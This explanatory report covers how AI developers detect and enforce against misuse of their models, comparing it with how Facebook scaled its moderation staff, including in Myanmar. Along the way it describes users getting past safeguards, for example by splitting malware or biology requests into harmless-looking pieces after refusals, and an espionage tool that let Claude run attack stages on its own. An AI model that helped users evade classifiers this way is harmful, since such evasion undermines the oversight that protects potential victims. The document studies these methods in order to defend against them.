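# How AI developers scale misuse enforcement when models gain dangerous capabilities

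## How AI developers find and stop misuse

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, sell access to AI models that can write software, explain laboratory methods and draft documents. A small share of their users try to use these abilities for crime or violence, so each company publishes a usage policy that sets out what people may not do with its models and employs staff to enforce it. Enforcement means finding violations and warning, restricting, banning or reporting the users responsible. The work resembles content moderation on social media, but social media moderators mostly judge posts meant for an audience, while AI developers judge private conversations partly written by their own models.

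Anthropic reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half, and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). These totals are a poor measure of dangerous use because the company also bans people for opening an account from a country it does not serve or for breaking its terms of service (*Safeguards warnings and appeals*).

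### From a request to a ban

A hypothetical customer with a monthly chatbot subscription spends three weeks asking for help cultivating a dangerous microbe. He asks directly at first, but after several refusals he switches to small questions that could come from any biology student.

The process starts before he signs up, with the written rule. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) lists terrorism, weapons development and attempts to get around its safeguards among the uses the company may prohibit. That is clear enough for his blunt questions but not for the later ones. Much of biology is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes, so policy staff have to write more detailed rules under the public one. OpenAI sorts biological content with a traffic-light scheme whose red level includes direct requests for help with bioweapons, according to *Risky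 Business*, an article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organisation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company brings in outside specialists, on terrorism and child safety for instance, to try difficult prompts on the model and look for gaps in the policy.

When he sends his first request, it goes through a classifier, an automated system that scores a prompt, reply or conversation for a given kind of harm. A high score produces a flag, which marks the conversation or account for a closer look. Anthropic makes its classifiers out of versions of Claude and runs several at once, each for one type of harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes two tiers of checks. A fast classifier picks out messages that touch on biology, chemistry or hacking. A slower model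 then compares the reply with a list of threats and blocks it if it falls into a high-risk class.

Triage means sorting flags before a person reviews them, and developers need it because false flags can far outnumber real ones. In an invented example, users hold 10 million conversations a day, 100 of which are truly dangerous. A classifier that catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest produces about 10,090 flags. Its precision, the share of flagged items that are real violations, is under 1%. At five minutes each, those flags would occupy about 105 reviewers working eight-hour days. A second automated check that discards 99% of the false flags and loses five of the real ones leaves 185 flags, 85 of them real, which two people can read in a day. Reviewers would still not see 15 dangerous conversations a day, 10 that the classifier missed and five that the second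 check discarded.

The hypothetical customer's account crosses the threshold after several blocked requests, and an enforcement analyst reviews the flagged activity to decide what to do about the account. At OpenAI, reviewers work in secure systems with limited access to user information. They read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time, because software can detect a worrying message without identifying the intent behind it, and a novelist and a poisoner may type the same sentence. The analyst can dismiss the flag, escalate it for closer review, or find a violation.

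Here the analyst notices that the innocent-looking questions followed the blunt ones and led in the same direction. This is an example of account-level detection, which means judging a user by the pattern of activity across conversations, payments and connections rather than by one message. It matters a great deal in biology because, according to NTI, OpenAI and the experts it consulted concluded that making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of sustained work with a model.

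A ban is the most severe of several responses to misuse. OpenAI usually responds to problematic content with a warning or a blocked reply, and bans users for egregious behaviour, according to *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. The Astra system card adds intermediate measures for accounts that raise biological or cyber concerns: extra monitoring, stricter blocking, loss of access to the most advanced biology or hacking capabilities, or a prompt to apply to a programme for vetted professionals.

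Enforcement is slower for businesses that build a model into their own products through an API (a connection between one company's software and another's). According to *Safety checks*, OpenAI's guidance for these customers, the company first responds to repeated high-risk requests with an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. Since that would punish every user of the product for one person's conduct, OpenAI asks businesses to attach an anonymous identifier to each end user so that it can block only the person responsible. However, OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier.

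The analyst bans the invented customer's account outright, and staff look for others he owns. OpenAI says it also bans a violator's other accounts and tries to detect new ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) counts a weapons operation as disrupted once the company has banned every account it can link to the people behind it. The report describes a group of freelancers in Russia who were building software for attack drones. They held nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance jobs, so an analyst reading any one of those eight alone would have found nothing to act on.

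A banned user can appeal. Both companies review appeals, and the results are one of the few public hints of how often enforcement goes wrong. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, about 3%. In the next half-year, it received 398,000 and overturned 42,000, between 10 and 11%. The share of successful appeals roughly tripled while bans rose almost eightfold. Faster enforcement may have led to more mistakes, but more lenient reviewers or a single faulty batch of bans could also explain the increase.

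In rare cases, a developer chooses to report a user to police or another authority without being asked, which is called a referral. OpenAI investigates cases more deeply when they show signs of serious real-world harm, and notifies police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. That threshold proved hard to apply.

In the last step, engineers can use what the analyst learned about the customer's approach to improve the classifiers. Anthropic launched new classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development in 2026 and credits its investigations with improving its safeguards. OpenAI's tests of its monitoring system include conversations that its investigators found.

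### Blocking a reply and acting on an account

AI developers use two kinds of intervention against misuse. Real-time blocking acts on a reply within seconds, while account action targets the user hours, days or weeks later.

Blocking prevents harmful text from reaching the user. It works even on a user's first message, before there is any history, and needs no human reviewer. Developers can also use milder measures. Anthropic can add instructions to Claude's prompt mid-conversation when a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware. OpenAI can pause a reply partway through, run a second check, then resume or stop it. Blocking is also the main defence where customers have zero data retention (ZDR), a contract term under which the developer does not store their prompts and replies after processing them, because analysts have little to read later.

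Blocking individual requests works less well when a user splits the work into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic describes an Iranian operator who used Claude to build malware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten of his openly malicious requests, but the safeguards performed less consistently once he spread the work over smaller, later sessions. In another case, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to source goods for customers in the Russian government and defence industry while evading European trade controls. He asked for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches. A classifier strict enough to block each of those requests would also block a lot of legitimate purchasing work.

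Account-level review can catch such patterns, and it can also follow up on requests that the classifier has already blocked. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on altering a virus, along with every related exchange, so nobody received anything dangerous. Investigators still looked further, partly because a military institute was going to carry out the research, and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models.

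But account action comes late. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a telephone surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, but the platform kept running because it relied on other AI models installed on local machines. Bans can also affect legitimate users. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" in a dual-use field, where security researchers and attackers do much of the same work.

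Developers increasingly combine the two methods. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter boundary for refusing requests, which it can switch on for accounts it considers higher-risk. This lets OpenAI limit the help a suspected user gets without closing the account or first establishing that the user has done something wrong.

### Who does the work

Policy writers draft the rules and revise them when cases expose a gap. Engineers and data scientists build the classifiers and the systems that send flags to enforcement analysts for review. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes specialised pipelines that route threats against other people to "a small team" authorised to ban accounts. The company did not say how many people are on the team.

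A threat intelligence team does a different job. Its investigators trace organised or skilled misuse, work out who is behind it and share what they learn. An analyst may need to decide only whether an account broke the rules; an investigator wants to know what the person was building, for whom, and with which other accounts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* sets out six steps for this:

1. Detect: find concerning activity through software, the enforcement team, outside intelligence partners or public sources.
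2. Investigate: establish what the user was doing and by what methods.
3. Attribute: identify who is responsible, where the evidence allows.
4. Disrupt: ban the accounts involved.
5. Strengthen: turn the findings into better classifiers, policies and product safeguards.
6. Share: pass relevant findings to governments, partners and the public.

In addition to using classifiers, Anthropic compares account activity with normal usage to find unusual spikes, and its staff monitor hacker forums and messaging platforms where people may discuss abusing the model. The staff's skills come largely from older industries. Jacob Klein, who leads the team, previously built the trust and safety organisation at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and worked on threat intelligence at Google, according to his RSA Conference speaker profile, *Jacob Klein*. People with that background know how fraudsters and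 spies behave online but may not know virology.

### Why a new capability strains every step

Developers can have very little warning that a model may be dangerous. In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had concluded "last night", from a few days of test results, that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Under OpenAI's rules, a model's cyber capabilities are critical if, for example, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra about four weeks later, on 3 September.

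When a model gains a dangerous capability, the rule against misusing it may not exist yet, or may fit only the older model. Until policy writers define what is prohibited, engineers do not know what to train a classifier to detect, and analysts have no clear basis for banning an account. A developer can avoid this by checking for potential misuse early. Anthropic's evaluations of a tool that lets Claude operate a computer showed, before its launch, that it could help people produce and distribute spam. Staff used that time to build new detection methods and a way to disable the tool for individual accounts showing signs of misuse.

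Classifiers are harder to prepare for a new capability, because engineers train and test them on examples and nobody has misused the capability yet. OpenAI fills the gap in its tests with synthetic examples of behaviour it has not seen from real users, but it cannot know how well those match what attackers will do until attacks occur. Developers also cannot reuse some of their older work. Classifiers that read a model's internal activity need separate training for each model, because the patterns differ.

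Reviewers may then receive flags they cannot judge. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) reports a similar shortage of expertise among the outside testers who attack the company's safeguards. Most skilled testers could not tell whether a biological answer was harmful, and most biologists had little experience of breaking models, so OpenAI paired them up. Any review team that must tell a vaccine project from a weapons project risks the same shortage. OpenAI also tried out its biology safeguards on models below its danger threshold, which gave it time to fix problems in human review. Testing safeguards before they are needed seems right, but it requires developers to know which danger is coming.

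After the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI employees kept finding problematic answers about biology, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Some users received step-by-step guides that employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report any of them to the authorities, and the law did not require it to. A developer that wants to report such a user needs an official who will take the call and can assess the science, and it cannot set up that contact alone in the middle of a case.

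Meanwhile, the ordinary workload rises as wrongly restricted users complain. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that the company's new safeguards would cause more friction than it intended and might block legitimate work, including some with no obvious link to cybersecurity. Anthropic's appeals page has a notice that replies are taking longer than normal because of a recent launch.

Engineers can quickly lower a classifier's threshold or restrict a feature. OpenAI can also apply Astra's stricter refusals to a suspicious account at once, but only because it trained the model to give them beforehand. A lower threshold sends more flags to the same reviewers, and if they cannot judge the biology, the queue just gets longer. OpenAI gained time by delaying parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. How much of enforcement can a developer expand in days or weeks, and how much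 depends on hiring, training and outside agreements that it had to begin months earlier?

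## What developers' misuse reports show: Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

Developers need to know whether dangerous use is growing in order to plan enforcement, and outsiders rely on what developers publish. The most detailed figures so far come from Anthropic's threat intelligence team. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They rated 33% of the accounts in the first half of that period as medium risk or higher, and 56% in the second. They concluded that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations, though the figures are also consistent with less alarming explanations.

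### How Anthropic chose and scored the accounts

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The 832 are only some of the accounts it banned for hacking-related violations that year. Guru and colleagues kept those with enough detail to work out the user's methods. For scale, the company banned about 2.1 million accounts for all reasons in 2025.

The team sorted the methods using MITRE ATT&CK, a database of attackers' behaviour run by the American nonprofit MITRE. ATT&CK lists tactics, which are an attacker's goals, such as getting into a network or avoiding detection, and the techniques for achieving each one. Every technique has an ID number, so security teams at different companies can be sure they mean the same thing. For each account, the team summarised what the user had done, picked out the techniques and matched them to ATT&CK's entries. This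 produced 13,873 observations, about 17 per account, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. An observation records that someone used Claude for a technique, whether or not an attack succeeded.

The team then gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score from 0 to 100, which adds up three parts:

- **Threat (up to 35 points):** how clear the user's intent was, how skilled they were and how they tried to avoid detection. Claude graded their skill from their prompts and tools.
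- **Vulnerability (up to 35 points):** how far the model could enable the harm, and through which product. Products that can automate actions scored highest.
- **Impact (up to 30 points):** actual or possible consequences, based on classifier scores and investigators' judgement.

Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues give the example of an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding tool who accidentally produces attack code that could spread by itself. Suppose this user scores 0 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 20 for impact. Multiplying gives 0, while adding gives 50, so the case is not overlooked. However, the total only measures how worrying an account is and does not predict whether an attack would work.

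### What the users wanted from Claude

Most of the users wanted help preparing an attack. They used Claude to develop malware in 560 of the 832 cases (67.3%) and sought help avoiding or disabling defences in 84.4%. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving between machines inside a network the attacker has already entered. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Of all the techniques, lateral movement was the best marker of a high-risk account.

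The signs investigators traditionally look for were much less useful. Technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20, according to *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study. An analyst who sorts cases by how skilled each user seems would therefore put many in the wrong order.

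The highest-scoring account, which belonged to a state-sponsored espionage operation, used 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as many. It stood out because its software let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human direction. ATT&CK has no ID number for this behaviour. Anthropic is building its own signals to detect it, but a shared vocabulary depends on MITRE, and the two organisations are in talks.

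### Did the attackers get worse?

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise from 33% to 56%. Some of the change in behaviour is probably real, though. They also found that users asked for different things in the two halves of the year. Use of Claude to find valid accounts inside a compromised network rose 8.9% and automated data theft rose 6.2%, while building attack tools fell 12% and phishing fell 8.6%. These shifts are better evidence than the scores because they do not depend on how the team awarded points. The typical account also used 16 techniques in both halves, a number that would probably have risen if investigators had simply started writing fuller summaries.

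It is hard to say how much, because the share can rise without any increase in dangerous users. For example, if each half of the year contributed 416 accounts and 139 of the first 416 were medium risk or higher, the share in the first half would be 33%. If investigators found another 139 in the second half but were busy and documented only 109 low-risk accounts instead of 277, the share would rise to 56% even though the number of dangerous accounts had not changed. Guru and colleagues also state that the number of people using AI for cyber operations is growing, but a sample chosen for its level of detail cannot establish this.

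An account's rating could also rise without any change in its user's behavior, for two reasons. First, classifier scores feed into the impact points, so a change to the classifiers could raise the rating. The team found that removing its grading of technical skill barely changed the ranking of accounts, but that check does not cover the classifiers. Second, the vulnerability points depend on what the model can do, so the same request may score higher when made to a newer, more capable model. That would be a real increase in danger, but it would come from Anthropic's product and not from a more skilled or determined attacker.

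Four figures would help separate these explanations, and the study gives none of them:

- **Total cyber bans in each half.** A sample that covered half of all cyber bans at first and a tenth later would point to changed selection.
- **Flags from a single version of the classifier, run over both halves.** A rise in flags per conversation could not then come from a better detector.
- **Active users.** If Claude's user base doubled, twice as many attackers would mean no change in the rate.
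- **Time from first misuse to ban.** A user who keeps an account for two months has more chance to reach the late stages of an attack than one whom Anthropic bans after two days. If bans were coming later, the rise would partly reflect slow enforcement. If they were coming sooner, the case for worse attackers would be stronger.

Anthropic already separates new detection from old in its child-safety figures. For the first half of 2026, it lists 12,614 reports of images that matched databases of known abuse material and 2,018 that came from a classifier for previously unknown material, so readers can see how much the classifier added.

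### What OpenAI, Google and Anthropic report

OpenAI has published threat reports since February 2024, mostly as collections of case studies. The February 2026 edition, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026), contains seven, including romance scams and covert political campaigns. A typical case study covers who the users were, how they behaved, what they got from ChatGPT and what effect it had. Later reports in 2026 were narrower and came out more often. OpenAI reported on two Chinese influence campaigns in June and one Russian campaign in August. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes two more campaigns, which OpenAI reported on 8 October.

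These reports count cases. In the June and August editions, OpenAI wrote that it had banned a "cluster" of accounts, without saying how many accounts it contained or how long they had been active, so readers cannot tell how quickly the company caught them.

The company's interests also influence which cases it publishes. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), the June report, describes campaigns that criticised American data centres and spread false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI rated the activity Category One on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence operation spreads beyond its own accounts, because it stayed on one platform and showed no sign of spreading. OpenAI needs data centres, so it had its own reasons to publicise a campaign with almost no audience, even if the report is accurate. The mix of published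 cases therefore doesn't reliably show which kinds of misuse are common or serious.

Google's threat intelligence group released an analysis of AI misuse in January 2025 and updated it that November in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025). New editions followed in February, May, September and November 2026, so the gap between them has shrunk from ten months to between two and four. They cover Google's own model, Gemini, and other companies' AI tools. The May edition also draws on work by Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins for clients. Google can therefore sometimes see an attack from the victim's side, while OpenAI and Anthropic mainly see the attacker's conversations. When it announced one of its reports, Google listed disabling malicious accounts among its measures against misuse but did not say how many it had disabled.

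Anthropic has published less regularly. It released case reports in March and August 2025 and an account of the espionage operation that November. In 2026 it released the 832-account study in June and, in September, a report that included biological cases. The June study stands out because it describes its sample and scoring method in enough detail for readers to criticise them.

### Can outsiders check the claims?

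Outsiders cannot read the conversations behind these reports, so they must take much of the evidence on trust. In the 832-account study, Anthropic supplied the accounts, the classifiers and the model that graded users' skill. Even the developer may not know what happened after a user left the chat. For example, OpenAI investigated a fake dating service, probably run from Cambodia. The operators' messages suggested that they were handling hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI said it could not verify either figure.

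Outsiders can check some cases more easily than others. Influence campaigns leave public posts and websites. OpenAI examined 36 articles on the website of a supposed expert institute for its August report, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, a test that anyone can repeat. Hacking cases sometimes overlap with other companies' findings. OpenAI (2025) tied a group of banned accounts to hackers whom two security companies, Proofpoint and Volexity, had already described. In at least one case, the email address used to register a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. But when Anthropic bans a user before any malware reaches a victim, outsiders have nothing to look up, and the study does not include a count of such cases among the 832 accounts.

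The argument for publishing these reports anyway is that each company sees only part of an operation. OpenAI found that one Chinese influence operator used several AI models alongside thousands of fake social media accounts. The Russian campaign in OpenAI's August report posted on Substack, Telegram, X, Facebook and LinkedIn, and the companies that run those platforms can search for related accounts once they know what to look for. Anthropic gave data from its study to the telecoms company Verizon for an annual report on data breaches. Security staff can act on a warning about a technique even if they doubt that risk rose from 33% to 56%. I expect this practical use to matter more than the headline trends.

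Complete openness could help attackers, who also study enforcement. The operators in one of OpenAI's June cases had analysed Facebook's systems to reduce the risk of losing their accounts. A developer could instead let an independent auditor confidentially rescore a random sample of accounts, which would test the ratings without publishing detection methods or users' conversations.

### Bans, appeals and staff numbers

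Of the three companies, Anthropic appears to be the only one that regularly publishes worldwide totals for bans and appeals. Figures that Anthropic (2025) released for the second half of 2024 extend the series to two years:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
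| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10–11% |

Bans fell by more than a third in early 2025 before rising. Some of the later increase may have nothing to do with misuse, because Anthropic may have started counting more kinds of bans. In August 2025, it described bans as a response to violations of its usage policy. By January 2026, its description also included violations of its terms of service and its rules on supported countries.

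Banned users appealed about 3.5% of bans in each of the last two periods, so the higher success rate of appeals did not come from a higher appeal rate.

The totals also count accounts rather than people. Anthropic found one reseller network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) blurs the difference in its report on a campaign to copy the abilities of OpenAI's model, citing more than 15,000 "user accounts" in one place and more than 15,000 "users" in another. Because Anthropic does not divide its bans by type of harm, outsiders cannot tell how many of the 11.4 million bans involved hacking or weapons.

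OpenAI's main transparency page, *Trust & transparency*, gives figures for government data requests and child-safety reports (126,597 in the first half of 2026) but no total for bans or appeals. Large-scale mistakes can therefore be hard to see. A support reply in an OpenAI forum thread, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, refers to a "mass suspension event" on 5 July 2026 that the company had since resolved. Regular appeal figures would show how such an event compared with an ordinary month.

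OpenAI publishes more about its users in the European Union, where the Digital Services Act requires it to report moderation decisions and complaints. However, OpenAI records warnings as suspensions and may count several actions against a single piece of content, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. Anthropic's report under the same law covers only some parts of Claude.ai. Neither company's EU figures are comparable with Anthropic's worldwide ban totals.

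The EU law also requires companies to describe the people they use for moderation. But neither company's main transparency page lists how many employees worldwide review flags or investigate misuse. Anthropic's published figures don't show whether it handled the surge in bans in early 2026 by hiring more analysts, automating more decisions or spending less time on each case.

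## How fast social media companies built moderation teams, 2017 to 2026

Facebook regularly reported the size of its growing moderation staff in 2017 and 2018, partly because US senators kept questioning its executives. It added about 1,000 people a month for most of a year. The hiring did little for users in Myanmar, where the company had almost no reviewers who could read Burmese.

### Facebook's pledge to double its staff

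In May 2017, after users had broadcast violence live on the site, including a fatal shooting in Cleveland, Facebook announced that it would hire 3,000 more moderators, as Fortune (2017) reported. A larger pledge followed that autumn, when senators asked the company about Russian propaganda:

- 31 October 2017: Colin Stretch, Facebook's general counsel, told the Senate that the company would double the 10,000 people working on security by the end of 2018, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Facebook to Throw 10,000 More Workers at Security Issues* (2017).
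- 17 January 2018: Monika Bickert, the head of product policy, repeated the pledge in *Testimony of Monika Bickert* (2018) and said that the review teams had grown by 3,000 people in 2017.
- 10 April 2018: Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, gave a total of about 15,000 for security and content review in *Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg* (2018).
- 5 September 2018: Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, told senators that the number had reached 20,000, according to IT World Canada (2018).
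- December 2018: Facebook (2018) put the team responsible for safety at around 30,000, of whom about 15,000 were content reviewers.

Facebook therefore kept its promise almost four months early. The last increase, of 10,000 people in three months, may not all have come from hiring. The company described the group slightly differently each time, and a wider definition would raise the total without any new hires.

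Social media companies were able to expand moderation this quickly because they used contractors. The Independent noted that the pledge included them. NYU Stern's *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (2020) found that outside vendors employed the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people who reviewed content on Facebook and Instagram. A vendor already has offices, recruiters and managers, so its client can buy a working team instead of building one.

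YouTube set a similar target in December 2017, when its chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, wrote that in 2018 Google would have more than 10,000 people working on content that might break its rules. NYU Stern counted about 10,000 for YouTube and other Google products in 2020, and about 1,500 at Twitter. It called all these numbers "grossly inadequate" for the volume of posts. Facebook's count of reviewers had not risen since December 2018 either, so both companies seem to have stopped expanding their review teams once they reached a round number.

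Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which parliament passed in June 2017, required large platforms to remove manifestly unlawful posts within 24 hours of a complaint and allowed fines of up to €50 million. That August, Facebook announced a second German review centre, in Essen, where a contractor would employ 500 people. Facebook was already hiring reviewers worldwide, but the law probably influenced where it placed them. The planned Essen staff was about eight times the size of Facebook's main team of Burmese-speaking reviewers in mid-2018.

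### Myanmar: about 60 reviewers for 18 million users

In 2012, about 1% of people in Myanmar used the internet. Foreign phone companies then entered the market, the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2, and Facebook became the only site many people used, according to Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018). In 2017, a military crackdown drove about 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, out of the country. A United Nations investigator said in March 2018 that people had used Facebook to incite violence and hatred against the Rohingya.

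Facebook had received warnings for years. An Australian filmmaker, Aela Callan, raised the problem with a vice president in November 2013. David Madden, who ran a technology hub in Yangon, gave a talk at the company's headquarters in 2015 about how people were using the site to stir up violence. At that time, reviewers in Manila who spoke only English handled much of the content from Myanmar. One told Reuters that when reviewers could not understand a post, they said so and left it to Facebook to resolve.

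The number of Burmese-speaking reviewers grew slowly until 2018:

| Date | Burmese-speaking reviewers | Facebook users in Myanmar | Users per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1 | not given | not given |
| 2015 | about 4 | 7.3 million | 1.8 million |
| June 2018 | about 60 | 18 million | 300,000 |
| November 2018 | 99 | 20 million | 202,000 |

The figures up to June 2018 come from Reuters, and the June figure covers only the main outsourced team. *Update on Myanmar* (Su, 2018) admitted that Facebook had been "too slow" and promised at least 100 reviewers by the end of the year. *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018) reported 99 reviewers in early November. The estimate of 20 million users comes from BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook commissioned.

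Facebook did not disclose these numbers readily. Shortly before Su's update, a company official would tell WIRED only that it had "dozens" of Burmese reviewers, according to *How Facebook's Rise Fueled Chaos and Confusion in Myanmar*. The company did give a worldwide figure of more than 7,500 reviewers working in over 50 languages, but such a total can hide a shortage in one country.

Facebook was slow to hire Burmese-speaking reviewers because it had not made the hiring a priority. Tens of millions of people speak Burmese, and Facebook added nearly 40 reviewers in five months once it was under pressure. Still, general recruitment would not have found them. Accenture, the contractor running the main Asian team, moved the work from Manila to Kuala Lumpur by 2016 because it expected to recruit Burmese speakers more easily there. Facebook had no office in Myanmar. Victoire Rio of the Myanmar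 Tech Accountability Network told Kyaw Ye Lynn and Su Myat Mon, in *On social media, cleaning up isn’t easy*, that Facebook's jobs in Ireland required permission to work there, so most recruits came from the diaspora, and many had not lived in Myanmar since most of the country came online. Rio also compared Myanmar's 202,000 users per reviewer with a global average of 115,000. People in Myanmar speak more than 100 languages, so even the 99 reviewers could not cover them all.

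More reviewers would not have been enough, because reviewers mostly checked posts that users had reported, and few people reported Burmese posts. Su blamed the reporting tools, users' unfamiliarity with the rules, and two incompatible systems for displaying text. Over 90% of phones in Myanmar used a system called Zawgyi, which could not properly display help pages written in Unicode, the international standard. Facebook's software also handled Burmese text poorly, and its translation feature turned a call to kill Muslims into a sentence about a rainbow.

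Detection improved faster than staffing. In the last quarter of 2017, Facebook found 13% of the hate speech it removed in Myanmar itself, and users reported the rest. Facebook's share rose to 52% in the second quarter of 2018 and 63% in the third. These percentages leave out hate speech that neither Facebook nor its users caught. In August 2018, Reuters found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking Rohingya and other Muslims still on the site, some of them six years old.

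### What fast growth cost

Moderators started work after little training. Facebook said in 2018 that new reviewers received at least 80 hours, or two working weeks, with an instructor. Former reviewers of Southeast Asian content told Reuters they often judged 1,000 or more items a day, which is at least one every 29 seconds over an eight-hour shift. Facebook replied that it set no quota and encouraged reviewers to take the time they needed.

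Zuckerberg wrote in November 2018 that review teams made the wrong call in more than one case in ten. At that rate, a reviewer handling 1,000 items a day would make at least 100 errors a day. In Myanmar, Rio saw wrong decisions increase in the third quarter of 2018, the same quarter in which Facebook reported its best detection figures. That October, Facebook took down a news agency's page for nearly 10 hours after the agency posted photographs of a nationalist monk's rally. The agency's founder believed that software had reacted to the faces in the pictures. If so, more reviewers would have prevented the takedown only if one of them had checked the decision first.

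The jobs were also insecure. Reviewers on Accenture's Asian project typically had one-year renewable contracts, often through temporary staffing agencies, and earned about $850 to $1,000 a month. High turnover makes it harder to expand a team. If a team of 100 loses 40 people a year, it has to recruit and train 40 more just to stay the same size, and it loses the knowledge of local slang and recurring offenders that those people had built up.

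Some moderators suffered lasting psychological harm. In May 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by US moderators who said that constant exposure to violent and sexual material had given them post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. The settlement covered 11,250 current and former moderators, an average of about $4,600 each before legal fees. Each would receive at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis would receive more. The total was about 0.3% of Facebook's 2017 profit, so it gave the company little financial reason to hire more slowly. Former moderators in Kenya, who reviewed graphic content for as little as $1.50 an hour, have also taken legal action over severe mental health problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian AI Moderation Mistakes Can Happen at Greater Scale* (2026).

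### Meta replaces reviewers with AI

Meta, Facebook's parent company, is now reducing the workforce it built. In March 2026, it said it would introduce more advanced AI systems for moderation "over the next few years", according to Social Media Today. It would also rely less on vendors such as Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). That spring, Meta cut about 8,000 jobs across the company, 10% of its staff, as The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) reported.

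The change went faster than "the next few years" suggests. By late June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises Financial Times reporting, describes a plan for language models to handle more than 90% of review requests for some types of content, rather than to replace 90% of the staff as Hutchinson's headline has it.

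Meta says that in its tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average when enforcing its rules and found 10% more actual violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) quotes the full statement. The result is plausible, given how often hurried reviewers made mistakes, but Meta has not published the underlying data. An average can also hide large differences between languages. And a system with a lower error rate can still make more errors in total if it makes more decisions. If human reviewers got 100 of every 1,000 decisions wrong, the AI would get 87 wrong, but if it made 1,200 decisions in the same period, it would get about 104 wrong.

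Employees gave the Guardian a much worse account. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) reports that one described moderation as running with "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. The same employee had tried to raise problems with particular teams and found those teams no longer existed. Others said Meta's AI struggles with nuance, especially outside English, and often removes legitimate posts. One said Meta was cutting full-time employees who handle complex cases as well as low-paid contractors, so the people best able to correct the AI were leaving too.

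The employees are anonymous, and outside evidence is mixed. Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, counted 210 incidents of account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. However, Bot Mutiny points out that nobody has shown how many involved AI, and Meta attributes most of the Brazilian cases to court orders or electoral rules. The leaders of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, see real potential in the new systems. *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, by Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, says that AI could reduce wrongful removals, improve coverage of neglected languages and spare people from viewing the worst material.

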